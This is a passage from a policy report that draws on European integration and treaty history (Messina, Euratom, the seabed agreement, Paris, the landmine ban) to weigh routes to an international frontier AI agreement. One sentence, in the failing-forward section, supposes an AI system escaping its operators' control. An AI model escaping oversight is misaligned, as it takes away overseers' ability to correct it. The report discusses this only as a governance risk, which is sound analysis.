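Spaak's committee began work in Brussels in July 1955. Four groups of specialists, on the common market, conventional energy, nuclear energy and transport, met every week from Tuesday morning to Friday evening. Deschamps, in *The Intergovernmental Committee created by the Messina Conference*, describes two useful rules. The experts could not start with institutions, the subject on which their governments disagreed most openly. They also had to treat the common market as a working hypothesis, which let them study how it could operate while their ministers still disagreed about whether to create one.

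Britain had sent Russell Bretherton, a trade official. The British preferred a free trade area, in which each member sets its own tariffs on goods from outside, because a customs union would have damaged their preferential trade with the Commonwealth. According to CVCE's *The position adopted by the United Kingdom*, they also feared that a common market might gradually lead to political federation. In November 1955 Spaak told Bretherton that only clear supporters of a customs union could take part in the next stage, and Britain left.

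Relying on experts did not resolve the political disagreement. By late November the talks were deadlocked. French delegates refused a binding timetable for the common market, and the Germans showed little interest in the atomic community. Spaak suspended the work when the French government fell, and he tried unsuccessfully to bring Britain back. The deadlock ended only after Adenauer instructed his ministers on 19 January 1956 not to let the talks fail and Guy Mollet, who strongly supported the project, became French prime minister at the end of the month.

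Uri, the German official Hans von der Groeben and a Belgian diplomat then went to the French coast to write a single report. They delivered it in April 1956, more than six months after the deadline set at Messina. The report did not bind any government, but it gave the six a coherent proposal to amend, so they did not have to start from six national positions. Treaty negotiations began on 26 June.

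### The bargain behind the Treaties of Rome

From February 1956 Adenauer insisted that West Germany would accept the atomic community only together with the common market, because he feared that France would accept the first and reject the second. Mollet's government wanted to sign the atomic treaty first, hoping that a success would change French opinion. Loth describes how the three governments with the most distinct demands reached agreement.

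| State | What its government wanted | What it resisted | What it settled for |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | An atomic community, help with the cost of its overseas territories, and social charges closer to French levels | Automatic opening of its market, and limits on its nuclear weapons | A $581 million overseas fund for five years, emergency trade protection, a vague text on social charges and a free hand on weapons |
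| West Germany | Secure ties to the West and markets for its exporters | An atomic community run mainly for France's benefit, and a treaty duty to shorten the working week | A common market tied to a much weaker atomic community |
| Netherlands | A customs union with a strong, independent commission | Further integration by single sectors, and high farm subsidies | A customs union with a weaker commission, and minimum prices for some farm products |

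The bargain nearly failed. On 3 October 1956 Britain officially backed a wider free trade area, and the German economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, urged his government to abandon the Brussels talks in favour of it. A meeting of the six on 20 and 21 October broke down over the length of the working week. American and Soviet pressure then forced Britain and France to halt their attack on Egypt in the Suez crisis. Adenauer was in Paris on 6 November, as the operation collapsed, and he and Mollet approved a compromise their officials had just drafted.

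The Suez crisis increased French support for a stronger Europe and made Mollet more willing to make concessions, but it did not create the deal. Mollet's government had already accepted in July that the two treaties might be signed together, and negotiators had been working on a common text for months. If the crisis had come in the autumn of 1955, the six countries would have had no draft to agree on.

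The six signed the treaties creating the European Economic Community and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in Rome on 25 March 1957. Mollet had prepared his parliament with a debate on Euratom in July 1956, which he won by 332 votes to 181, and another on the common market in January 1957. He submitted the treaties immediately after they were signed so that opponents would have no time to organise. The Assembly approved them on 9 July by 342 votes to 239, and both entered into force on 1 January 1958.

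### The favoured project did worse

Monnet had expected the most from Euratom. According to Su, Monnet had no confidence in the common market until October 1956, when he learned that Adenauer fully supported it and that French voters might accept it for its economic benefits. Christian Pineau, Mollet's foreign minister, later called Euratom "the smokescreen behind which the Common Market had hidden itself".

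Governments reduced Euratom's powers at almost every stage. France kept its nuclear weapons programme outside the Community's control. West Germany secured the right to buy fuel elsewhere if Euratom could not supply enough or set improper conditions. Governments dropped a joint uranium enrichment plant, which France badly wanted, because its partners were reluctant and the United States opposed anything that might help France build a bomb. Euratom kept ownership of the most sensitive nuclear materials, but users could do as they wished with them if they followed the safety rules. The common market, meanwhile, completed its customs union ahead of schedule.

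Nuclear energy had looked easy to integrate because it had few established interests to resist a common authority. That also meant few companies stood to lose if the project shrank. The common market had supporters as well as opponents, because many firms already traded across borders and were pressing for lower barriers. Nuclear technology also had military uses, and West German ministers preferred to work with the Americans and British, who were more advanced. Governments can therefore guard their independence closely even in a narrow, technical sector.

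### Spillover and its critics

The political scientist Ernst Haas built a theory on the Coal and Steel Community in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958). Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, explain its central idea, spillover, through three kinds of pressure:

- Functional pressure arises because sectors depend on each other. States that share a market for coal but set their own freight rates can still favour their own mines, so they have to agree on transport too.
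- Political pressure comes from companies, unions and parties that begin to lobby the new institutions. If they benefit, they ask for more integration.
- Officials in those institutions add pressure of their own. They broker deals in which each government gains something for what it concedes, and they have an interest in wider powers.

Haas at first thought the process was more or less automatic, and he predicted that a European political community would emerge before the common market's 12-year transition ended. In 1965 de Gaulle withdrew French ministers from the Community's meetings for months, and in the 1970s Haas declared his theory obsolete.

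Other scholars argued that national interests had driven integration from the start. The economic historian Alan Milward held that governments gave up powers where this helped them deliver growth, farm incomes and welfare at home, so integration strengthened the nation state. He also argued that spillover did not explain why integration began. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik explained the major treaties as bargains among governments that mainly pursued the economic interests of their own producers. In his account, the results reflected each state's bargaining power. He objected that Haas's theory could not predict which domestic coalitions would push a government towards or away from integration.

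The critics' account fits the main decisions of 1954–57 better. Functional pressure was real, since freight and energy costs did affect coal and steel, but governments did not simply extend the Coal and Steel Community as the High Authority had proposed. Beyen proposed the common market as an alternative to sectoral integration, and heads of government settled the hardest points themselves. Moravcsik's emphasis on economic interests does not fit everything either. Loth argues that politics drove the new Community more than economics did, and Adenauer overrode his own economics minister to save it.

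Haas was right that the existing institution, the High Authority, mattered, though it contributed mainly people and experience. Uri, who drafted the compromises, ran its economics division. Franz Etzel, its vice-president, helped persuade Adenauer not to let France have Euratom before the common market.

Later versions of the theory make weaker claims. Schmitter, a former student of Haas, added other outcomes, including "spill-around", in which governments create separate bodies without common powers, and "spill-back", in which they withdraw from commitments. Niemann argues that functional pressure works only if governments find it compelling, which is more likely when they value the original goal and the link to the next field is strong. His example is the removal of border checks inside the EU. Governments wanted free movement, but none would give up its own checks without common rules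 on visas and asylum.

### Failing forward

A more recent theory holds that the weakness of each deal leads to the next one. Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier introduced it in the 2016 article *Failing Forward* and revised it in *Failing forward* (2021). Governments with different preferences agree on the minimum that all can accept, which leaves an institution with gaps. The gaps later help to cause a crisis, and governments repair the institution with another minimal deal that leaves new gaps. The theory's main example is the euro. Its members shared a currency without adequate common arrangements for banks and public finances, and they added some of these piecemeal during the debt crisis.

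The three scholars expect this result when a crisis is widespread, unfamiliar and a threat to the institution's survival, when common institutions already have some powers in the field, and when retreat would do great damage. Abandoning the euro could have ruined a member state, so even sceptical governments chose to add to the common system. By contrast, EU governments did little about attacks on the rule of law in Hungary and Poland, because opponents of action found persuasive reasons for delay. The pattern can also undermine itself if voters see only a series of emergencies.

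"Failing forward" explains the euro better than it explains the 1950s. The Defence Community never existed, so gaps in its design could not cause a crisis. The six states could also retreat from integration easily, and they did so in defence.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

This history is only an analogy for AI. In *International Integration* (1961), Haas asked whether other regions could copy Europe's method. Niemann and Schmitter caution that his theory assumes developed, diversified economies and democratic politics. Political spillover would be much weaker in China, where companies and unions cannot freely organise against the government or ally with foreign counterparts.

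The six were also allies under American protection. Uribe Henao credits the United States with reducing divisions among European states and encouraging their early integration. Because the United States protected them both, France and West Germany could bargain over tariffs without worrying that a deal would give the other a military advantage. The United States and China have no such protector, and each sees the other as the main threat. The analogy fits a group of American allies better, but most of them have no frontier AI developers to regulate.

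Frontier AI is only partly comparable to coal and steel in its physical visibility. Mines and steelworks cannot move, and inspectors can count what they produce. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that frontier AI also depends on huge, visible infrastructure and a concentrated supply of chips, so international rules could focus on five to ten companies. This assumes that progress continues to depend mainly on more compute. A data centre also looks much the same whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, and a trained model, unlike a steelworks, can be copied. The European timetable is a poor fit for AI too, because the six needed 31 months to get from Messina to a treaty in force, long enough for several generations of frontier models.

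The largest difference is that the members of the Coal and Steel Community were not racing each other. A French steelmaker could lose business to a German one, but neither government expected a lead in steel to give the other lasting military superiority. Frontier AI is more like nuclear energy in 1956, a new technology with civil and military uses in which the leading countries had much to protect. The six governments weakened their common institution most in that field.

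Failing forward has an even weaker basis in AI. The network of national testing institutes has no powers that governments could expand, and a government could leave it with almost no consequences. The theory also assumes that the parties survive each failure and can correct it. That assumption was reasonable for a banking crisis but may not hold if an AI system escapes its operators' control.

### Lessons that survive these differences

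Governments that disagree about a goal can still authorise a serious study of how it would work. The Messina formula committed no government to the outcome, yet it produced a draft that was ready when political conditions improved. It depended on a chairman, Spaak, who had political influence and was free to continue without an unwilling participant. The expert group on autonomous weapons cannot do this because it works by consensus and Russia remains a member. Spaak could let Britain leave because the common market worked without it, but limits on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China.

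Linking gains across issues is also worth copying, because it gave each of the six something to show its parliament, such as the overseas fund for France. The benefit of limits on AI is mostly avoiding a disaster, which is harder to show to voters, so negotiators would probably need to add other benefits, such as access to chips or AI services. Mollet also held preparatory debates and submitted the treaty to parliament quickly, which is a useful model for any treaty that needs a vote.

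Monnet's misjudgement of Euratom is a reason to pursue more than one route. He understood the governments involved as well as anyone, yet he backed Euratom, which was a weaker project than the common market. The common market survived partly because the foreign ministers at Messina had kept both projects under consideration.

Governments should not count on cooperation on an easy subject spilling over to a hard one. Uribe Henao observes that European integration advanced after 1954 without a matching security dimension. An AI agreement that began with shared testing or technical standards could likewise grow for years without ever limiting a dangerous model. The Spaak Report, published in English as the ECSC High Authority's *The Brussels Report* (1956), planned the common market's growth in three four-year stages and tied the timing of every other measure to the removal of customs duties.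 An AI agreement could also set the next steps, their dates and the method of deciding on them while its members still want the first step.

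## Choosing whether to rescue, replace or bypass the old text

After the French Assembly rejected the European Defence Community treaty, the six governments set it aside and signed a simpler one. Governments with a stalled treaty can also ratify it late, amend the parts that some states reject, replace its binding targets with national pledges, or negotiate in a forum where the objectors have no veto. Or they can start again with a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions first and leaves specific duties to later protocols. The best option depends on why the treaty stalled, and governments can lose years by choosing the wrong one.

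### Ratifying late

Few treaties set a deadline for ratification, so a signatory can usually ratify long after the others. The United States signed the Genocide Convention in 1948, and the Senate approved it in 1986. Late ratification is the easiest route because nobody has to renegotiate the text. But it depends on the earlier ratifications remaining valid, and European lawyers have been arguing since 2024 about how long they last.

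Their test case is the Defence Community treaty, which four of its six signatories ratified in 1953 and 1954. In *European Defense Integration after Trump's Re-Election* (2024), Federico Fabbrini, a professor of EU law in Dublin, proposed reviving it. He argues that the treaty would enter into force if France and Italy ratified it now, whereas changing the EU's own treaties would need 27 ratifications. Italian politicians took up the idea. *Ratifica ed esecuzione del Trattato che istituisce la Comunità europea di difesa* (Borghi, Renzi and colleagues, 2025) is a Senate bill to ratify the treaty, and a member of the lower house introduced another that April. In September 2026 Manfred Weber, president of the centre-right European People's Party, also called for reviving the treaty. According to Adnkronos' *Weber rispolvera la "Ced"* (2026), he worries that a far-right minister could one day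 control a much stronger German army.

In *Reviving the 1952 European Defense Community*, Fabbrini (2026) bases the legal case on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state that has ratified a treaty remains bound until it formally withdraws, and none of the four states that ratified the Defence Community treaty has done so. He also thinks the treaty's age is no obstacle. A League of Nations protocol on statelessness adopted in 1930 entered into force in 2004, once ten states had ratified it. France never formally rejected the Defence Community, because the Assembly's 1954 vote was on a procedural motion that postponed ratification indefinitely.

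The legal scholar Robert Schütze disagrees in *On Reviving the 1952 European Defence Community* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Under Article 59 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty ends if all its parties conclude a later one on the same subject and either they intend the later one to govern that subject or the two are too incompatible to apply together. In his view, the six signatories did this in October 1954, when they agreed to create the Western European Union. The Defence Community treaty also required governments to consult each other if some signatories had not ratified within six months. They did, but the consultations failed with the French vote, and all six turned to the Western European Union instead.

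Fabbrini and his colleague Franz Mayer answer in *Why the European Defence Community Can Be Revived* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that when European governments mean to abandon a treaty, they say so. In 2007, for example, EU leaders declared that they had abandoned the proposed European constitution after French and Dutch voters rejected it. A later reply, *Reviving the EDC Treaty is Legally Feasible* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), argues that the Western European Union was not a substitute for the Defence Community, because it only revised a 1948 defence pact so that West Germany could join, and left military matters to NATO.

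Schütze also considers the treaty's 50-year term to have ended in 2004. This objection is weak if the term runs from entry into force, as it did for the Coal and Steel Community. He makes a stronger objection, about consent, in his rejoinder, Verfassungsblog's *Again, the European Defence Community Is Dead, Let It Rest in Peace* (2026). In 1968 Germany repealed the constitutional amendment that had allowed it to join, and its constitutional court now treats control of the armed forces as fundamental to the state. He also argues that EU law assumes that member states keep national armies, which the Defence Community would have abolished. Fabbrini and his colleagues respond that EU law leaves states free to pool their forces, and that a government cannot normally cite its own constitution to escape a treaty, so Germany would have to withdraw if it no longer wanted to be bound.

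Schütze probably has the better argument on replacement. Fabbrini's precedents show that delay alone does not end a treaty, but they don't show what happens after every signatory has switched to another arrangement. No court has decided the question, and a ruling might matter little, because France and Italy could hardly create a common army with Germany if its government denied that a 1953 vote bound it.

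Reviving the treaty would therefore require new political consent from the states that had already ratified it. *Getting Serious about European Defence Integration* (Fabbrini, Goulard and colleagues, 2025) comes close to accepting this. The paper acknowledges that the treaty does not deal with nuclear weapons or cyber warfare and leaves out most EU members, and it suggests a conference to amend the text and admit new states. All six founding members would have to ratify the admissions, which would let today's parliaments in the four states that ratified in the 1950s reaffirm their support. With those extra steps, the route would need more than two votes.

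Late ratification suits the Council of Europe's AI convention because its signatories still want it and its broad principles will not become outdated quickly. A frontier safety treaty would become outdated much sooner because its technical limits would be based on the models that existed when delegates wrote it. Its drafters could avoid a dispute like the European one by stating when unused ratifications lapse and who may extend them.

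### Amending what the holdouts reject

Waiting does not help if states object to what the text requires. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention covered almost every use of the oceans, but industrialised countries objected mainly to Part XI, which put mining of the deep seabed, outside any country's jurisdiction, under an International Seabed Authority. The Authority would have its own mining company, the Enterprise, and private miners would have to share technology with it. The United States voted against the convention, and West Germany and Britain joined it in refusing to sign. Iceland was the only developed country among the first fifty to ratify (Anderson 1995, *Resolution and Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*).

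In 1989 the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN, offered to discuss the convention without preconditions. The secretary-general, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, began informal consultations the next year. By then the dispute was easier to settle because companies no longer expected to mine the seabed before the twenty-first century, the Cold War was ending, and many governments were relying more on markets.

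The consultations took 15 meetings over four years. According to the United Nations' overview, *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*, delegates listed nine difficulties. By early 1992 they had broadly agreed on detailed solutions to five, including costs, voting and the Enterprise. For another three, including production limits, they set only general principles and left the details until mining was near. They later dropped the ninth, environmental protection, because they no longer disagreed about it.

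Delegates then had to choose a legal form. They considered a protocol amending the convention, two kinds of interpretative agreement and an additional agreement to cover the transition. They wanted a binding result, but developing countries opposed a formal renegotiation of Part XI, and few governments wanted a new conference that might reopen other settled questions. In August 1993 diplomats from several developed and developing states circulated a draft known as the "boat paper". It did not commit their governments, but Anderson calls it a decisive turning point. That November the convention received its sixtieth ratification, so it would enter into force a year later whether or not the talks had finished.

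The General Assembly adopted the agreement on 28 July 1994, by 121 votes to none with seven abstentions. It overrode much of Part XI without changing the wording:

- States must read the agreement and Part XI as a single instrument, and the agreement prevails wherever they conflict.
- A state that ratifies the convention after the agreement's adoption accepts the agreement as well.
- States that had already ratified the convention could sign the agreement under a simplified procedure, which bound them a year after its adoption unless they objected.
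- Governments could apply the agreement provisionally from November 1994, so that the Authority would not start work under two sets of rules.
- Full entry into force required 40 states. These had to include seven of the 13 countries that had invested in seabed mining, and at least five of the seven had to be developed countries.

The agreement entered fully into force in July 1996. Germany and Italy had ratified it by January 1995, and France, Japan, China, Britain and Russia had all joined by the end of 1997. A United Nations record lists 153 parties, and the Dutch Treaty Database shows that Kyrgyzstan and Cambodia have joined since September 2025. The convention has 171 parties, so more than a dozen states that ratified the convention early have never formally accepted the changes.

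The United States has still not joined. It signed the agreement the day after its adoption, and President Clinton sent both texts to the Senate that October. The Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Agreements Under the United Nations Convention* (2026) recounts that the Senate's foreign relations committee recommended approval in two Congresses, most recently in 2007, but the full Senate never voted. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under American law for seabed mining in international waters. The Authority replied that it alone can regulate such mining.

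The rewrite thus won over the holdouts whose governments could get the treaty ratified. In the United States, it satisfied the president but not enough senators, and by then the developing countries had already made their concessions. The same Senate did approve a narrower 1995 agreement on fish stocks, which the United States could join without accepting the main convention.

A supplementary agreement could work for an AI treaty if one part of it, such as access to model weights, was the obstacle. The seabed negotiators had more time than AI negotiators would, because the industry they were arguing over was decades away. Developers are already building frontier models, so a similar four-year negotiation could finish after the systems it was meant to cover had been replaced.

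### Replacing common targets with national pledges

Some governments reject any binding limit that others help to set, but will accept one they choose themselves. Climate negotiators used this between 2009 and 2015. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol had set binding emission targets only for industrialised countries, and the United States never ratified it. Delegates met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree on a successor, but could not settle which countries it should bind. In the final hours, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short political accord under which each country would write its own pledge. Several states, including Bolivia and Venezuela, objected, so the conference only "took note" of the accord.

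Governments built their next climate agreement on the Copenhagen accord, even though the conference had looked like a failure. In Cancún a year later, they brought the pledges into the UN process. In Durban in 2011, they set 2015 as the deadline for an agreement that would apply to every country. They then asked each country to publish its intended pledge before the final conference, and in November 2014 the United States and China announced theirs together. By the time delegates met in Paris, more than 180 countries had submitted pledges, so they negotiated mainly over rules, money and review.

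The Paris Agreement makes the procedure binding but not the targets. Each party must submit a pledge, report on its progress and submit a new pledge every five years. The other parties expect each new pledge to be more ambitious than the last, but a party that misses its target breaks no rule. This design allowed President Obama to join without asking the Senate. On the last day of the talks, American negotiators had a "shall" changed to "should" in a sentence about developed countries' targets, because a binding target might have required a Senate vote. The agreement entered into force less than 11 months after it was adopted.

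The Paris Agreement has been as easy to leave as to join. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The pledges made so far would also not meet the agreement's goal of holding global warming well below 2°C.

Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, proposes a similar arrangement for AI in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Pearls and Irritations). Governments would make commitments and update them regularly. They would also accept mandatory incident reporting, shared standards for evaluating models and independent testing of the most dangerous systems. Political bodies could impose consequences on governments that ignored their commitments. Palacio borrows these stricter elements from nuclear non-proliferation, arguing that testing and verification have to make up for weak trust. However, governments accepted the Paris model largely because it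 had no penalties, so her version would bring back some of the objections that pledges are supposed to avoid.

Pledges also work better for emissions than for frontier AI. A country that cuts its emissions does some good even if its neighbours do nothing, but one developer that released a dangerous system could cancel out the restraint of all the others. Emissions can also be measured in tonnes, while governments could describe their AI safeguards in terms that nobody can compare. Pledges could still work for testing and reporting, where each additional country helps. A five-year cycle would be much too slow, so governments would need to review their pledges at least once a year.

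### Leaving the blocked forum

Pledges attract nearly every state because they require little. Supporters of the landmine ban accepted a smaller membership in return for strict rules. In May 1996 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who decide by consensus, tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban they had not yet negotiated. Delegates completed the text in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and stayed out when the others refused. In Ottawa 122 states signed the treaty, which entered into force in March 1999.

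Norway used the same method against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. After the older forum failed to agree on negotiations, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin. In 2011 members of the older forum failed to agree on a weaker protocol, which the United States supported.

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. The bans still had effects, including in countries that hadn't joined. Parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the American manufacturer Textron stopped making cluster bombs in 2016. The effects weakened once governments felt threatened. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and landmines in 2024, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania,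 Finland and Poland have since left the landmine treaty.

Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could take this route if the Geneva talks produce nothing by 2028. The main military powers probably wouldn't join, but a ban can still protect people from the weapons of the states that do. The case for leaving is much weaker for frontier AI. A treaty without the United States and China could regulate what frontier developers sell in its members' markets, but not the models most of them train at home.

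### Starting with a framework convention

Governments sometimes agree that a problem needs a treaty before they agree on what the treaty should require. In a framework convention, they settle the aims, set up a regular conference and a secretariat, and decide how to adopt protocols. Each protocol is a separate treaty, so a state can belong to the framework and decline a particular protocol. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer contained few specific duties, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later.

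José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who study AI and international law, argue for a framework convention on AI instead of a collection of separate agreements. Its main attraction is flexibility, since governments could add a protocol on a newly discovered danger without reopening the rest of the convention, and they would already have a place to negotiate it.

The protocols may come late, or not at all. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992, but its first protocol, the Kyoto Protocol, did not take effect until 2005. The World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco convention has only one protocol, on illicit trade, which took effect in 2018. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which hosts the talks on autonomous weapons, is also a framework with protocols, and its members have not adopted a new one since 2003. In the meantime, a government can cite its membership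 in the framework as evidence that it is acting.

That weapons convention offers a partial safeguard. Delegates finished three protocols along with the main text in 1980, and every state that joined had to accept at least two of them. An AI framework could likewise open with one modest protocol, perhaps on incident notification, that every member must accept. Governments could also try to build on the Council of Europe convention, which is already called a framework, but they'd be attaching frontier rules to a human-rights treaty that excludes national defence and that China has not signed.

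### Matching the route to the cause

Before choosing a route, governments should ask whether the agreement would still be useful without the state that is blocking it. If so, they can go ahead without it. If not, they have to find out who inside that state objects and what those people would accept. The table gives a suggested first route for each cause of a stall, and a sign that the route is not working.

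| Cause of the stall | Route to try first | Sign that it is time to change route |
|---|---|---|
| A leading power sees no gain | National pledges with frequent review | Its pledge contains only what it was already doing |
| Checking would expose secrets | A supplementary agreement with less intrusive checks | It rejects those checks too |
| A parliament or ruling party refuses | Late ratification if the timing is wrong, or a supplementary agreement if particular clauses are the problem | The missing votes do not appear by a set date |
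| One state can block consensus | A new forum that votes | The treaty would achieve little without that state |
| Governments disagree about AI's importance | A framework convention with one protocol attached | Members miss the date set for the next protocol |
| The subject changes meaning | Separate protocols for the parts that governments still support | Leaders reopen those parts as well |

Suppose the United States and China sign a treaty that caps the size of training runs and lets inspectors visit large data centres. China is ready to ratify it. In the US Senate, 58 senators support it, nine short of the 67 it would need if all 100 voted. The treaty would be nearly useless without the United States, so moving to another forum would not help. The treaty has stalled because the Senate will not approve it, and the next step is to ask the 42 opponents for their reasons.

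If at least nine of the opposing senators object mainly to one clause, such as foreign inspectors' access to model weights, the two governments could replace that clause through a supplementary agreement. The Senate could also attach conditions to its approval, which might avoid a new negotiation if China accepted them. In either case, American negotiators should obtain public commitments from nine of those senators before asking China for a concession, an assurance the seabed negotiators lacked when they made their concessions.

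The nine might instead object to the timing, or to giving the president a success before an election. The treaty could then wait, because a treaty stays before the Senate from one Congress to the next, and both governments could observe the cap in the meantime. The Senate never voted on SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union largely kept to its limits until President Reagan abandoned them in 1986. Officials could also start to build the inspection system, as they did for the nuclear test ban, whose monitoring network operates even though the treaty is not in force. The arrangement would be fragile, and a cap on training runs would become outdated far sooner than a limit on missiles.

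If more than a third of senators oppose any binding limit on American developers, no new wording will win them over. The president could then ask Congress to approve the agreement as ordinary legislation, as Congress did in 1972 for an interim deal with the Soviet Union on offensive missiles. Unlike a treaty, this would need a majority in the House of Representatives. It would also need only a majority in the Senate, but Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate, so supporters would have to find two more senators instead of nine. The president could probably put some parts into effect without Congress, such as a channel for reporting incidents, and should do so at once, whatever the senators' reasons for opposing the treaty.

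China might distrust an agreement that a later Congress could undo with a new law. But a ratified treaty would not be much safer, since the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without a Senate vote. China's willingness to continue would probably depend more on whether it could check American compliance than on the legal form Washington chose.

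## Choosing a first area narrow enough to agree on

Whatever legal route governments take, they must decide what the new agreement should cover first. A cap on the most powerful models would address the greatest danger, but the leading powers are least willing to accept it. A narrower subject is easier to agree on but may achieve very little. Nuclear diplomats faced this choice between 1946 and 1968, after their first and most ambitious plan failed.

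### From the Baruch Plan to the non-proliferation treaty

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan at the United Nations to put atomic energy under an international authority. The authority would control uranium and have a monopoly on every dangerous nuclear activity. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto over punishments for violations. By the end of the year the plan had no prospect of Soviet agreement.

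*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that Moscow saw the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will reject any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead. China, whose developers are behind, would raise this objection to a freeze on AI development, while the United States would resist a cap that let Chinese developers catch up.

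Diplomats next tried a subject that could benefit many countries. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and in August 1955 scientists from 73 countries met in Geneva to exchange research, much of it previously secret. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* credits this conference with drawing attention to nuclear safety and creating a forum for nuclear diplomacy during the Cold War. That may overstate the conference's role, since governments were already negotiating over Eisenhower's agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957 with the Soviet Union as a founding member. At first it could inspect only where a state had invited it or accepted its help.

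Sharing peaceful technology also spread the means to make weapons. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974.

Negotiators on nuclear testing limited their treaty to what they could verify. In 1958 scientists from both blocs agreed on the outline of a monitoring network, but instruments could not reliably tell small underground explosions from earthquakes. Inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites to tell the difference. The United States asked for seven visits a year and the Soviet Union offered at most three, so the 1963 treaty left out underground tests. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both superpowers carried out more tests after it than before.

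The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty went further. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the agency inspect their nuclear material. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, this became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. Diplomats could not have created that shared interest through conferences, but when it appeared, they had an agency with 11 years' experience to carry out the inspections.

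### Five tests for a first subject

This history suggests five tests:

- Both rivals would suffer if they failed to deal with the problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives the example of a rival losing control of a system far more capable than people, from which no state would gain.
- Cooperating reveals little of military or commercial value. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, warn that experts from rival countries could spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or disclose by accident what their own country's systems can do.
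- Each side can see whether the other is complying, as it could with nuclear tests in the atmosphere.
- The first step is useful even if nothing follows. The 1963 treaty protected people from fallout although the arms race continued.
- The first step builds something that later agreements need, such as the agency's corps of inspectors.

The second and third tests conflict, because a country that shows more evidence of its compliance also reveals more sensitive information. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) suggests tiered access, which limits the most sensitive information to the fewest people. It argues that binding global rules are unrealistic under present mistrust and recommends starting with deals between two countries or pilots in one sector. Godek and Elmgren find in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that American and Chinese officials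 keep talking when they meet regularly, keep the scope narrow and both see some value in the talks.

### What rivals can share safely

Governments need to know more exactly what a rival might learn. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks. Joint work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help a rival catch up. It could expose other secrets, such as weak points in digital infrastructure that researchers study to estimate the damage from AI cyberattacks. A partner could also use the work to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

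The paper compares four fields on these risks and finds two safer: shared protocols and research on verification, meaning methods for checking that others keep an agreement.

Verification research is relatively safe because a checking method only has to confirm a claim. If a country declares how much compute it used to train a model, the method needs to test only that figure. The Open Skies Treaty worked on this principle. Its members flew over one another's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so each knew in advance what the others would see. Some risk remains, because inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems, and a partner might plant a flaw in the tools that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

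Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what all sides already know. The danger is more political, because governments and companies sometimes use standards bodies to favour their own interests.

Evaluations, the tests of what a model can do, are more sensitive. Testers try to draw out a model's best performance, and their techniques can also improve the model. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A good test of a dangerous skill also gives developers a target. Tests for false or biased content raise these concerns much less. Shared infrastructure ranges from harmless testing software to computing clusters that a partner could use to train a dangerous model.

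These ratings are the researchers' judgements and cover only the risks of cooperation, not its benefits. The paper can therefore show whether an area passes the leakage test, but not whether it passes the other four.

The technical simplicity of the first area also matters. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. American officials could explain the early locks without revealing how the weapons worked. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz summarises, finds that more complex nuclear safety technology required close technical cooperation and much more trust. A method for controlling one company's frontier model is probably closer to that complex technology, while a form for reporting an accident is closer to the early locks.

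### Where governments already agree

Another way to look for a subject is to compare policy documents. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes a Cambridge study of 1,041 documents from nine international bodies, among them the UN, NATO and the African Union. The researchers expected rival camps but found similar priorities, including accountability for automated decisions, data protection, security cooperation and uses of AI in health and climate policy.

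The bodies differ mainly over methods. To make AI decisions open to challenge, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials who authorise the use of AI, while the South-East Asian group ASEAN wants citizens told when AI affects a decision about them. Turbov argues that governments should accept different rules that achieve the same result and begin with shared practical problems such as climate adaptation and pandemic preparedness.

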